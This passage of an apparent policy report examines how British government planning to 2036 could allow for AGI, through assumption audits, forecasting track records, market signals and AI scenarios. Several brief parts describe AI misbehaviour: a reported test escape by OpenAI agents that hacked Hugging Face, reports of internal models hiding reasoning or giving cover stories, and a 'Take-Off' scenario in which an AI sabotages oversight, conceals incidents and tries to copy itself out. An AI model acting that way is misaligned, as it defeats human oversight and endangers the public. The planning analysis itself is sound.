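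**Wages.** Income tax and National Insurance bring in roughly two-fifths of British government revenue, most of it from wages. Suppose the economy produces £100, of which £60 goes to workers and £40 to owners of businesses and property. The government takes 35 per cent of the workers' share and 20 per cent of the owners' share, so it collects £29. If AI moves £10 from workers to British owners, revenue falls to £27.50, about 5 per cent less, and ordinary growth could soon make up the loss. If the £10 goes to foreign AI companies that pay no British tax on it, revenue falls to £25.50, about 12 per cent less, probably when more people need benefits. Kendall points out that the most powerful models are in the United States and China. The Treasury should therefore worry about who owns the AI as well as how many jobs it replaces.

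**Graduates.** A child who is eight in 2026 will be old enough for university in 2036, so the plan's promises to children depend on what employers will want after the plan ends. Graduates in England repay their student loans only from earnings above a threshold, and taxpayers eventually cover whatever is not repaid. If AI lowers graduates' pay, the government loses loan repayments as well as income tax.

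**Skilled thinking.** The assumption that skilled thinking will stay expensive could fail to the government's benefit. Suppose design, legal work and analysis make up 30 per cent of the cost of a reservoir. If AI makes them almost free, the reservoir will cost almost 30 per cent less, though it will still need concrete and diggers. A regulator that spends nearly all its money on casework could save a much larger share. But residents who could never have afforded a barrister could also use AI to challenge the reservoir at every stage, and the delays might cost more than AI saved on the design work.

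**Legislation.** The government announced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in July 2024 and was still promising to pass it at the end of November 2026 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Days earlier, a cyberattack had forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Ministers now plan an amendment that only commits them to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services. If AI time horizons keep growing at their recent pace, they will increase about a hundredfold in two years, so a law that takes that long could be out of date when it comes into force.

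AI companies' voluntary commitments can fill the gap for a time. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The chair of the Commons science committee then asked the AI minister whether such commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Parliament can also legislate quickly when it has to. It passed its emergency coronavirus law in under a week in March 2020, but speed helps only if ministers already know what they want the law to require.

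**Attackers.** Burnham told the committee that victims had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, and "AI-assisted" can cover anything from a better-written email to an attack that AI largely carries out. Investigators were still examining the attack on the benefits department, though the Prime Minister's Office thought its speed and nature suggested AI tools. Still, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). On that timeline, a plan that runs to 2036 would face the danger near its start. A national care service that keeps its records and pays its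 staff online would be exposed from its first day.

**Rivals.** This is close to the assumption the RAND team found in 1987. Kendall reports that American venture capitalists invested $194 billion in AI last year, more than six times the total for the EU and Britain combined. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a lead that would once have taken decades to build might take a few years. Britain would then depend heavily on its allies' AI. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, reports that Burnham used a UN speech in September to announce an AI defence partnership with the United States and to press for global AI rules, which President Trump rejects. Planners could easily miss the assumption about rivals, since the Sunday Times expects the plan to be "relentlessly domestic in focus".

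The two tests also remove assumptions from the list. A national care service depends on finding enough people to do hands-on care until 2036, and the government would have to redesign the service if robots could do most of it. But AI has improved fastest at work that a computer can check, and bathing or lifting a frail person isn't that kind of work, so the assumption is load-bearing but fairly safe for ten years. The assumption that civil servants will draft routine letters themselves will quite possibly fail well before then, but the plan wouldn't have to change if it did.

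### Computing places at American universities

American computing departments show how an assumption that a plan depends on can fail. Computing was until recently one of the fastest-growing subjects, and a department that expected this growth to continue would have hired staff and added places. In autumn 2026, undergraduate enrolment in the subject fell by more than 12 per cent, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026).

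Suppose a department had 1,000 undergraduates in 2025 and planned for growth of 6 per cent a year. If enrolment instead fell by 12 per cent in 2026, the department would have 1,060 places and only 880 students, leaving about a sixth of its places empty. It could not undo a new building or permanent appointments within a year.

The press links the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs, but nobody has proved the cause. American computing enrolment also dropped after the dot-com crash of 2000 and later recovered. The cause matters when the department decides whether to sell a building, because the students might come back. It matters less to the audit, because the department needed applications to keep rising and could have listed that assumption without knowing what might break it.

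If AI is the cause, the assumption failed long before AGI could replace programmers. Applicants choose courses based on the jobs they expect to find four years later, so enrolment can collapse while most programmers are still employed. A British minister planning university places to 2036 should therefore check what sixteen-year-olds believe about graduate jobs as well as how many such jobs there are.

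### How the audit goes wrong

The most dangerous assumptions can seem too obvious to write down. One of Dewar's examples is "Life will go on pretty much as it has for the last few years". In late 2000 he and his colleagues told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to be counting on the economic boom to continue. The planner was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished.

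RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a summary of the book, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had "forgotten" they were making. Success makes this worse, because an assumption that has held for years becomes part of an organisation's routine. Dewar recommends showing outsiders a list of the plan's load-bearing assumptions and telling them it contains all the planners could think of, since people enjoy pointing out what is missing. To find assumptions that AI could break, a planner can also ask, for each target, who will do the work and who will pay for it. Most plans rest on the unwritten assumption that people will do the work and wage earners will pay for it.

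Talking about AGI in general terms can discourage this kind of checking. In 2024 the management professor Ethan Mollick noted in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that very few organisations allowed for continued improvement in AI, even when they planned a decade or more ahead. Enthusiasts described a superintelligence that nobody could plan for and sceptics dismissed the idea, so both gave managers a reason to do nothing. "Would we still need this building if half our casework took no staff?" is much easier to answer than "Are we ready for AGI?"

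An audit can also produce too many assumptions. Dewar says that a plan for an international alliance may contain hundreds, which is more than a minister will read. One way to rank them is to multiply the chance that each will fail by the money that depends on it. An assumption with a 10 per cent chance of failing and £40 billion at risk scores £4 billion, so it ranks above one with an 80 per cent chance and £2 billion at risk, which scores £1.6 billion. The numbers will be rough, but ranking this way keeps the list from filling up with failures that are likely but put little money at risk. Planning can add new assumptions too. For example, a government that decides to save money by moving care assessments onto an AI system now assumes that the supplier will stay in business and keep its prices down.

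Kendall wants Burnham to avoid the mistake of treating AI as one chapter, but her remedy could repeat it on a smaller scale if every department writes an AI strategy and leaves its main plan unchanged. It would be better to make whoever writes each chapter list what they would change if any of the six assumptions failed, perhaps using the government's own AI scenarios. The new cabinet committee could require this.

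Separate chapters also hide the chance that several assumptions will fail together. Suppose each of the six has a 10 per cent chance of failing by 2036. If the failures were independent, the chance of all six failing would be one in a million. But if each would fail if and only if AGI arrived, the chance would be 10 per cent. A department that looked only at its own assumption would see a 10 per cent risk in both cases, and might reasonably accept it. The Treasury can't look at the risks one at a time, because it could lose tax revenue in the same years that more people claimed benefits and more hospitals needed money to recover from cyberattacks.

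## Knowing where trend-based sensing fails

The figures behind a treasury's short list of assumptions can look ordinary until just before a trend breaks, and sometimes during the break. Watching those figures and revising the plan when a trend starts to turn is cheap and works for most of what governments plan for, but it can give little or no warning of such a break.

### Curves that look alike at first

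Suppose an office tracks how much of one kind of work AI does, with the initial amount set to 1. One forecaster expects steady growth of about 10.5 per cent a year, which gives e^(0.1t) after t years. Another expects the amount to follow 1/(1 − t/10), which starts growing at the same rate but increases without bound as year 10 approaches.

| Year | Steady growth, e^(0.1t) | Accelerating growth, 1/(1 − t/10) | Gap |
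|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.43 | 6% |
| 4 | 1.49 | 1.67 | 12% |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 21% |
| 6 | 1.82 | 2.50 | 37% |
| 8 | 2.23 | 5.00 | 125% |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10.00 | 307% |
| 10 | 2.72 | no limit | – |

If each reading can be up to 10 per cent too high or too low, the office can't reliably tell the curves apart in year 3 or year 4. A reading of 1.6 in year 4, for example, fits either one. Year 6 is the first year in which a single reading is certain to distinguish them, because it would be at most 2.0 on the steady curve and at least 2.25 on the accelerating one. That leaves four years, or one planning cycle for an American agency.

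Measurement error can also hide acceleration in growth rates, because a growth rate compares two readings and both can be wrong. The accelerating curve grows by 11 per cent in the first year, 14 per cent in the third and 20 per cent in the fifth. But if each reading can be off by 10 per cent, the third year's growth could look like anything from a 6 per cent fall to a 40 per cent rise.

Even with perfect readings, an office will forecast badly if it fits the wrong kind of curve. If it assumed a constant growth rate and calculated that rate from the year-4 value of 1.67, it would forecast 2.8 for year 8, when the true figure is 5. It could just as easily forecast too high, because growth that will soon level off can look the same in its early years.

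### Figures that are late, hidden or capped

Official statistics and surveys describe the past, and statisticians often revise them. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked AI researchers, economists and other specialists for forecasts since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about the share of American working hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. The experts saw a starting value of 2 per cent, a draft paper's estimate for November 2024. A later draft gave a range of 1.6 to 6.6 per cent, with a midpoint of 4.1. The median forecast of 18 per cent therefore meant ninefold growth from the original starting value, but only about fourfold growth from the revised midpoint.

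Trend-based forecasts can miss even when they start from current figures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people who forecast the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure by December 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters had assumed that revenue would double or triple, but even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

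Published figures also leave out models that companies haven't released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) writes that both companies have models "far more powerful" than their public ones and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, and the article doesn't measure the gap. But at the recent pace of progress, even a six-month lead would let internal models handle tasks about three times as long as public ones can. If the companies stopped releasing their best models, someone following public ones would see progress level off while it continued in private.

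The Riemann hypothesis shows how quickly public evidence can go out of date. On 12 August 2026, Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported in Scientific American that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with an unreleased version of Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

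If AI starts to speed up AI research, the first signs will probably appear inside the companies too. Sarma and colleagues note the most useful evidence, such as internal productivity figures and records of who wrote which code, belongs to the companies. Even the companies may see less than they used to. Mills's sources say researchers have caught the most advanced internal models hiding their reasoning or giving cover stories.

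Test scores have a ceiling. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent and human experts about 90. GPT-4 reached 86.4 per cent in 2023, and since then many leading models have scored in the high 80s. A planner who followed only this test would have concluded that progress nearly stopped in 2023. Scores can also overstate a model's ability. In one experiment that Sarma and colleagues cite, researchers removed an answer option from MMLU questions, and GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing option 57 per cent of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions in training.

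### Missing abilities and broken relationships

Some effects of AI depend on several abilities at once. Suppose an insurer needs AI to read a claim, check the policy, calculate the payment and detect fraud. AI learns to do the first three well between 2026 and 2029, but a person still has to check every claim for fraud, so the insurer's staffing hardly changes. In 2030 AI learns to detect fraud, and the insurer can automate the whole job. Banks and benefits offices may have been waiting for the same ability, so an employment trend that looked reassuring for years could turn downward in all of them at once.

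A superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) interviewed in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a battery that capabilities charge faster than society discharges it. He was discussing a technology that has to get past regulators city by city, where a slow discharge makes sense. A software supplier can give every customer a missing ability in one update, so an insurer's back office could start using accumulated capabilities much faster.

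Planners also rely on relationships between statistics, and these can stop holding when people's circumstances change. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about economic policy in 1976, and it is known as the Lucas critique. In earlier decades, high inflation had usually come with low unemployment, which suggested that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But workers and firms came to expect the inflation and set wages and prices accordingly. In the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

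Electricity planning could go wrong in a similar way. American electricity use barely rose between 2007 and 2021, although the economy grew by about a quarter. A grid planner could have concluded from those years that economic growth no longer required more power. That pattern was real, but it came from an economy that wasn't building AI data centres. LEAP's median expert now expects AI to use 7 per cent of American electricity in 2030, up from about 1 per cent in 2025.

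The same caution applies to any ratio that depends on human work, such as tax receipts per pound of output or office space per customer. More years of data don't make such a ratio safer to use if all the data come from before AI could do the work.

### A news-watching exercise for 2026

The technology publisher O'Reilly tried a careful version of trend-based sensing in *What If? AI in 2026 and Beyond*. It treats news items as points on vectors with a size and a direction, and uses them to assess which future is likely. Its two main scenarios are the "economic singularity", in which AI does most cognitive work well enough to transform the economy within the decade, and Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology". It also lists signs that investment in AI is a bubble.

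Most of the signs can be scored against the evidence of December 2026, at least roughly:

| Sign | What it was meant to suggest | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A leap in capability that surprises even insiders | singularity | yes, in mathematics |
| Robots that do useful work in unfamiliar places | singularity | no clear breakthrough |
| Job losses across many industries | singularity | no, with US unemployment at 4.0 per cent |
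| Demand for AI computing that matches or exceeds supply | singularity | probably |
| AI that is useful but still needs human checking | normal technology | yes |
| Success in coding that doesn't carry over to science, medicine or law | normal technology | wrong for mathematics, still plausible for medicine and law |
| Regulation and liability that slow adoption | normal technology | yes, in medicine for example |
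| Anthropic going public before OpenAI | normal technology | Anthropic has gone public |
| AI companies and their suppliers financing one another | bubble | yes |
| Company projects that stall at the pilot stage | bubble | mixed, with wide use but little reported effect |
| Investors who demand profits | bubble | partly, with a sharp fall in AI shares |

Two of these scores need explanation. Anthropic mainly blamed its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 on expensive short-term computing contracts, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That suggests it needed more computing power than it had arranged in advance. The Bank of England called AI's financing arrangements "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026).

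So signs of all three futures appeared in the same year. O'Reilly had guessed well, writing that the most likely outcome was "something in between", with AI transforming some industries while others resisted for decades. O'Reilly also trusted reports from people using AI at work more than surveys of corporate attitudes, and expected adoption to come gradually and then suddenly.

But several signs did little to distinguish the scenarios. O'Reilly said that Anthropic probably going public first was "a very strong normal technology signal", because it showed a company building an ordinary business. The same company's AI then proved the Riemann hypothesis. A company can make money from customers whether or not its models are about to transform the economy, so the share sale should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of the odds.

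None of the signs concerned mathematics, and the closest one, about coding skills failing to transfer to science, pointed the wrong way. The tone of AI leaders was also a poor guide. O'Reilly noted that AI's boosters were backing away from predictions of imminent superintelligence. A year later, according to Mills, OpenAI's Sam Altman praised a proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's alignment lead said progress was becoming too fast to keep safe.

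### What forecasters expected

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have changed by more than a decade within a few years. AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, a shift of 13 years, which is longer than a ten-year plan. Sarma and colleagues also report that the median on the forecasting site Metaculus, which uses an easier definition of AGI, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Nobody can check these forecasts against the outcome yet, but such large revisions are a reason to treat any single date as provisional.

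Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a later forecast from LEAP's survey of April and May 2026. The median expert thought there was an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100. If it came, they expected it by 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039, which implies an overall chance of roughly 20 per cent by 2039. The survey's demanding definition of AGI requires AI to beat a professional in the top 10 per cent at 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost.

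A planner shouldn't use LEAP's figure for "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as a probability. The panel's founding paper gives it as a 23 per cent chance, but *A major flaw* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the survey asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone could answer 23 per cent while being certain that most of the panel would not choose "rapid".

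Short-range forecasts about mathematics are easier to check, and most were too low. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists predicted when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent. Across the olympiad and three AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 per cent and specialists 24.6 per cent. The four errors probably share a cause, since a forecaster who underestimates language models will be wrong about all of them.

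The next test was the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In August and September 2025, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave AI a 10 per cent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

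The experts' forecasts are close to what the past trend would give. People had solved one of the problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution, by anyone, was about 9 per cent by the end of 2027 and 19 per cent by the end of 2030. Many of the experts with lower forecasts cited this slow record or argued that such problems needed deep new concepts. Some with higher forecasts relied on a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive. He said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half, and a rival company solved one twenty months after his statement.

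Other forecasts were no better. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median of December 2035 in June 2026, though only 17 people had answered, and the question required AI to work independently and the result to pass peer review. In November 2025, 230 forecasters on another Metaculus question, isinlor's *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI?* (2020), gave AI a 38 per cent chance of solving the next problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected it to stand until 2035. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that the proof was a huge surprise even after the autumn's earlier results.

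Some of the low forecasts may still count as correct. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and some forecasters gave low numbers for that reason. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that nobody had claimed the money by 3 December and that OpenAI would not seek it. A forecast that was correct only because of the award rules would not help a planner who needed to know when AI could do such mathematics.

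Outsiders were sometimes right to be more cautious than insiders. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, but it didn't. The tournament's forecasters were also too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Superforecasters expected it to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So forecasters sometimes expect too much change, though most of their recent errors on AI capabilities have come from expecting too little.

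### Whether markets do better

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so market prices might be more reliable than surveys. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this idea to interest rates in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023). People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in twenty years, and even less if they expect to be dead. Either belief should reduce saving and push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Long-term real rates were low, so they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI soon.

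In the simplest version of a standard formula, the real interest rate is r = d + g, where d is people's impatience and g is the expected growth of their incomes. With d at 1 per cent and g at 2 per cent, the rate is 3 per cent. If everyone were sure that growth would reach 30 per cent a year, the rate would be 31 per cent. Thirty-year inflation-protected American government bonds paid only about 2.5 per cent in 2025, so investors weren't sure of explosive growth.

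But low rates are much weaker evidence against a modest probability. Suppose investors see a 10 per cent chance that growth will jump to 30 per cent after ten years and stay there. In the model, a bond that pays out in thirty years is worth almost nothing to people who have become that rich, so the chance of a jump cuts its price by about 10 per cent. Spread over thirty years, that raises the interest rate by only about 0.35 percentage points. Inflation or government borrowing could easily mask such a small rise, so planners can't rule out a 10 per cent risk by looking at bonds. Even a 50 per cent chance would raise the rate by only 2.3 points.

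In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell, though one would expect them to rise if each release had made investors more confident of explosive growth. The releases may have disappointed investors, or made extreme outcomes, good or bad, look less likely. The sample of releases was small, so other news could also have affected the result.

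Share prices fell in autumn 2026 while AI's capabilities rose quickly. On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 per cent to 24,315, about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came during this decline. By 4 December the Nasdaq was at 24,187, almost the same as on 5 November.

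The fall in tech stocks is weak evidence about AGI. Reuters's *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) attributes it to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and politicians slowing the construction of data centres. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect from individual companies. AI could transform the economy while competition kept those profits low, and a financing crisis could ruin a company even if its technology worked. A lasting fall would still matter to a planner, because companies that can't raise money will buy fewer chips.

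The companies' own spending is another market signal. Sarma and colleagues put the annual AI investment of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion, but each firm may be spending partly because it fears falling behind the others. The firms that predict AGI soonest also tend to be among the largest investors, so their forecasts and their spending aren't independent evidence.

### Which trends to extend, and for how long

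Despite these failures, extending trends has a better record than most people's judgement. In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and specialists failed to beat a simple rule that continued the current trend, and even the median of the whole group did not clearly beat it. Many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, which favoured the rule. But in Epoch AI's review of 2025, following trends also worked well for AI tests, where scores change quickly. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The largest error on a test was in cybersecurity, where the forecast was 62 per cent and the result was 82, partly because some forecasters ignored the trend and relied on how hard the test looked.

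Extending the trend in computing power also pointed to earlier dates before most experts accepted them. A 2020 model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, based on the computing power that AGI might need, gave a median of about 2050. That was twenty years earlier than Metaculus at the time and ten years earlier than the experts surveyed in 2022, although the definitions differed. Metaculus and the experts have since moved towards or past Cotra's date. Extending the trend in AI time horizons has worked well too. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that AI could handle week-long projects by late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration continued. METR's figure was 27 hours in November and, at its current pace of growth, would reach a 40-hour week in about January 2027.

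The hard part is choosing which trend to extend. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts expected the time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, almost exactly what the old seven-month doubling time gives. Before the survey had closed, a new model reached 3.1 hours. The 3.6-month doubling time that METR later measured would have given about 7.6 hours by the end of the year.

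A planner can deal with this by projecting both the old rate and the new one forward, and stopping where the two forecasts would lead to different decisions. Starting from 27 hours, the time horizon after one year would be about 90 hours at the old rate or 270 at the new one. Either is long enough to threaten a contract for routine programming, so the planner can act without choosing between the forecasts. After two years they differ by a factor of nine, and after five years by a factor of about 270.

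The periods below are rough judgements on the same principle:

| Trend | How long to extend it | When to stop sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Number of young people reaching 18 | ten years or more | a large change in migration |
| Length of drug trials | ten years | a proposal to change the rules |
| Computing power for training AI | two or three years, since companies order chips and power in advance | companies struggle to raise money |
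| AI time horizons | one or two years, at both rates | companies stop releasing their best models |
| Scores on a single test | until the best models reach about 80 per cent | signs that models have seen the questions |
| AI companies' revenue | one year, with a wide range | a financing crisis |
| Employment and wages in computer-based work | one year | AI gains an ability that the work was waiting for |
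| Employment in hands-on care | several years | robots begin doing the work outside trials |

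## Writing scenarios that include AGI and rehearsing them

A planner who extrapolates AI time horizons only two years ahead needs another way to think about the last eight years of a plan that runs to 2036. The usual way is to write several scenarios for those years and test the plan against each. Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has done this for AI twice and describes its method in enough detail for other organisations to copy.

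### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

GO-Science wrote its first set of scenarios quickly, for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and consulted more than 70 experts. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) starts from five "critical uncertainties", factors that are very important to the future of AI and hard to predict: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

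For each of five uncertainties, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. The team compared every pair of outcomes and threw out the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative, and the team wrote a full story for each.

Comparing outcomes in pairs is quick, but each decision has a large effect. If a team has five uncertainties with two outcomes each, deciding that two outcomes can't occur together removes eight of the 32 combinations, one for each way the other three uncertainties could turn out. The team should therefore be able to defend every pair it rules out.

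GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, updates the set and has six uncertainties. Labour displacement used to be part of adoption, but GO-Science separated the two because widespread use of AI need not mean widespread job losses. Each scenario gets a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
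|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means many companies and countries have leading AI and ordinary users can afford it. A high score for security means AI stays under human control and helps criminals less.

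The scenarios follow three capability paths. Progress slows after 2028 in Slow Burn and Open Frontier. It continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy until AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. It accelerates sharply in Take-Off. Putting two scenarios on the same path is useful because it shows how much depends on things other than the technology. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have almost the same AI, but in the first, unemployment is stable and wages rise, while in the second, unemployment reaches recession levels and most of the profits go abroad. A treasury could learn more from comparing these two than from comparing Slow Burn with Take-Off.

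The Slow Burn scenario already appears to underestimate AI's abilities. In it, AI can by 2030 complete tasks in fields such as software that would take an experienced person days, but has trouble producing new insights. In November 2026, METR's estimate of the length of tasks AI could complete was 27 hours, or more than three working days, although at a success rate of only 50 per cent. AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis that month. The scenario's low adoption of AI is still plausible.

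None of the five scenarios combines very capable AI with organisations that are slow to use it, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, but admits this may be wrong. Its 2023 set included a scenario that scored 5 for capability and only 2 for use. Anyone who borrows the 2026 set should add a scenario with capability at 5 and adoption at 1, because much of the disagreement about AGI is over whether that combination could last.

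### Take-Off

In Take-Off, AI takes over AI research and improves rapidly. From 2029, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and make decades' worth of scientific discoveries in a few years. Clinical trials are faster than ever but still delay new drugs.

The leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the US government, which gets each new system first. Britain and other close intelligence allies get limited access several months later, and the public gets it several months after that. China has nationalised its AI industry and is close behind. Major developers have stopped publishing models that anyone can download.

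During training, the leading system picked up goals that its developers neither intended nor noticed. It sabotages work that might limit its freedom to act, and hides this so well that each incident looks isolated. A leaked memo suggests it tried to copy itself to an outside server. Officials dismiss the warnings for fear of losing the race. The system now controls critical infrastructure, and although people still formally approve major decisions, they almost always accept recommendations they can't fully understand.

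Unemployment rises above recession levels while the economy grows as fast as in the post-war boom. Only half of the people whom AI replaces find new jobs. Spending by the rich and an investment boom sustain growth, so the usual link between high unemployment and a weak economy breaks. GO-Science also looks ahead to 2040, when the AI might attack infrastructure or help to create weapons to keep its power. In the most extreme case, this could threaten humanity's existence.

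The growth is modest for an extreme scenario. Britain's economy grew by about 3 per cent a year during the post-war boom, a tenth of the rate in forecasts of explosive growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a set of numerical scenarios that Anthropic published in September 2026, has an extreme case in which GDP is 32 per cent higher by 2030, which would be about 7 per cent a year over four years. GO-Science allows for unprecedented growth in the 2030s but gives no figure.

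A treasury that used only Take-Off would therefore rehearse mass unemployment and loss of control without learning what very fast growth does to interest rates or pensions. It could fill the gap with economists' scenarios. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) work out how different combinations of faster productivity growth, job losses, greater inequality and a larger share of income for capital would affect American federal debt.

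### No probabilities and no British policy

GO-Science doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, because it considers the uncertainty about AI too deep for calculation to resolve. The scenarios also overlap, so the five probabilities would not add up to 100 per cent. Britain in 2030 could, for example, have both the cyberattacks of Open Frontier and the hospitals of Augmented Growth.

But a department has to decide how much to spend on each possibility. Without odds, it will probably treat all five scenarios as equally likely or ignore the ones that seem strange. Planners can put odds on the three capability paths, because progress by 2030 will have slowed, continued or accelerated, and only one of these can be true. They could start with, say, 20, 50 and 30 per cent, and revise these as new evidence comes in. The stories can stay without odds, as illustrations of what might happen on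 each path.

GO-Science also leaves out of its scenarios anything the British government might do. If Transformation Economy already included a reform of unemployment benefits, nobody could use it to test that reform. This makes the scenarios less realistic, and in 2023 GO-Science itself called it "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030. It also left out any mostly good scenario, since most of its experts thought a good outcome would require government action. It added Augmented Growth in 2026 to balance the set.

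A scenario without British policy also leaves out British mistakes, such as a department signing a ten-year contract in 2027 with an AI supplier that fails in 2029. Each department has to add its own commitments to the scenarios before it can use them to test those commitments.

The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenario set. It assumed that highly capable AI would exist and asked how the health and care system would deploy, govern and benefit from it. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended them further into the future, and checked them in interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry.

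Assuming that AI will be capable is reasonable after the results of 2026. Dropping both slow scenarios is riskier, because the three that remain score 4 or 5 for adoption, and medicine is one of the fields where slow adoption is most likely. The department redefined adoption to suit health care, which may have helped, but without at least one slow scenario it can't rehearse a future in which it pays for AI that hospitals barely use.

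A hospital could ask in more detail what Take-Off would mean for it in 2031. Its AI would be about six months behind the best, while a hostile state attacking its network might have a better one. More people would apply to be porters and care assistants because offices were laying off staff. The hospital might also have less money because income tax receipts had fallen. It can work through all of this without deciding whether the AI has secret goals.

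### One detailed story instead of five

GO-Science gives few dates. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) instead present their best guess at what would happen as a detailed, dated story. They wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then discarded the draft and repeated the process. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has AI that outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027 and uses it to speed up its own research. The story later splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

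Writing this way forces authors to be consistent. If the company trains a huge model in June, it must have bought the chips and found the electricity by then. Readers can also check the story as time passes, which they can't yet do with Take-Off.

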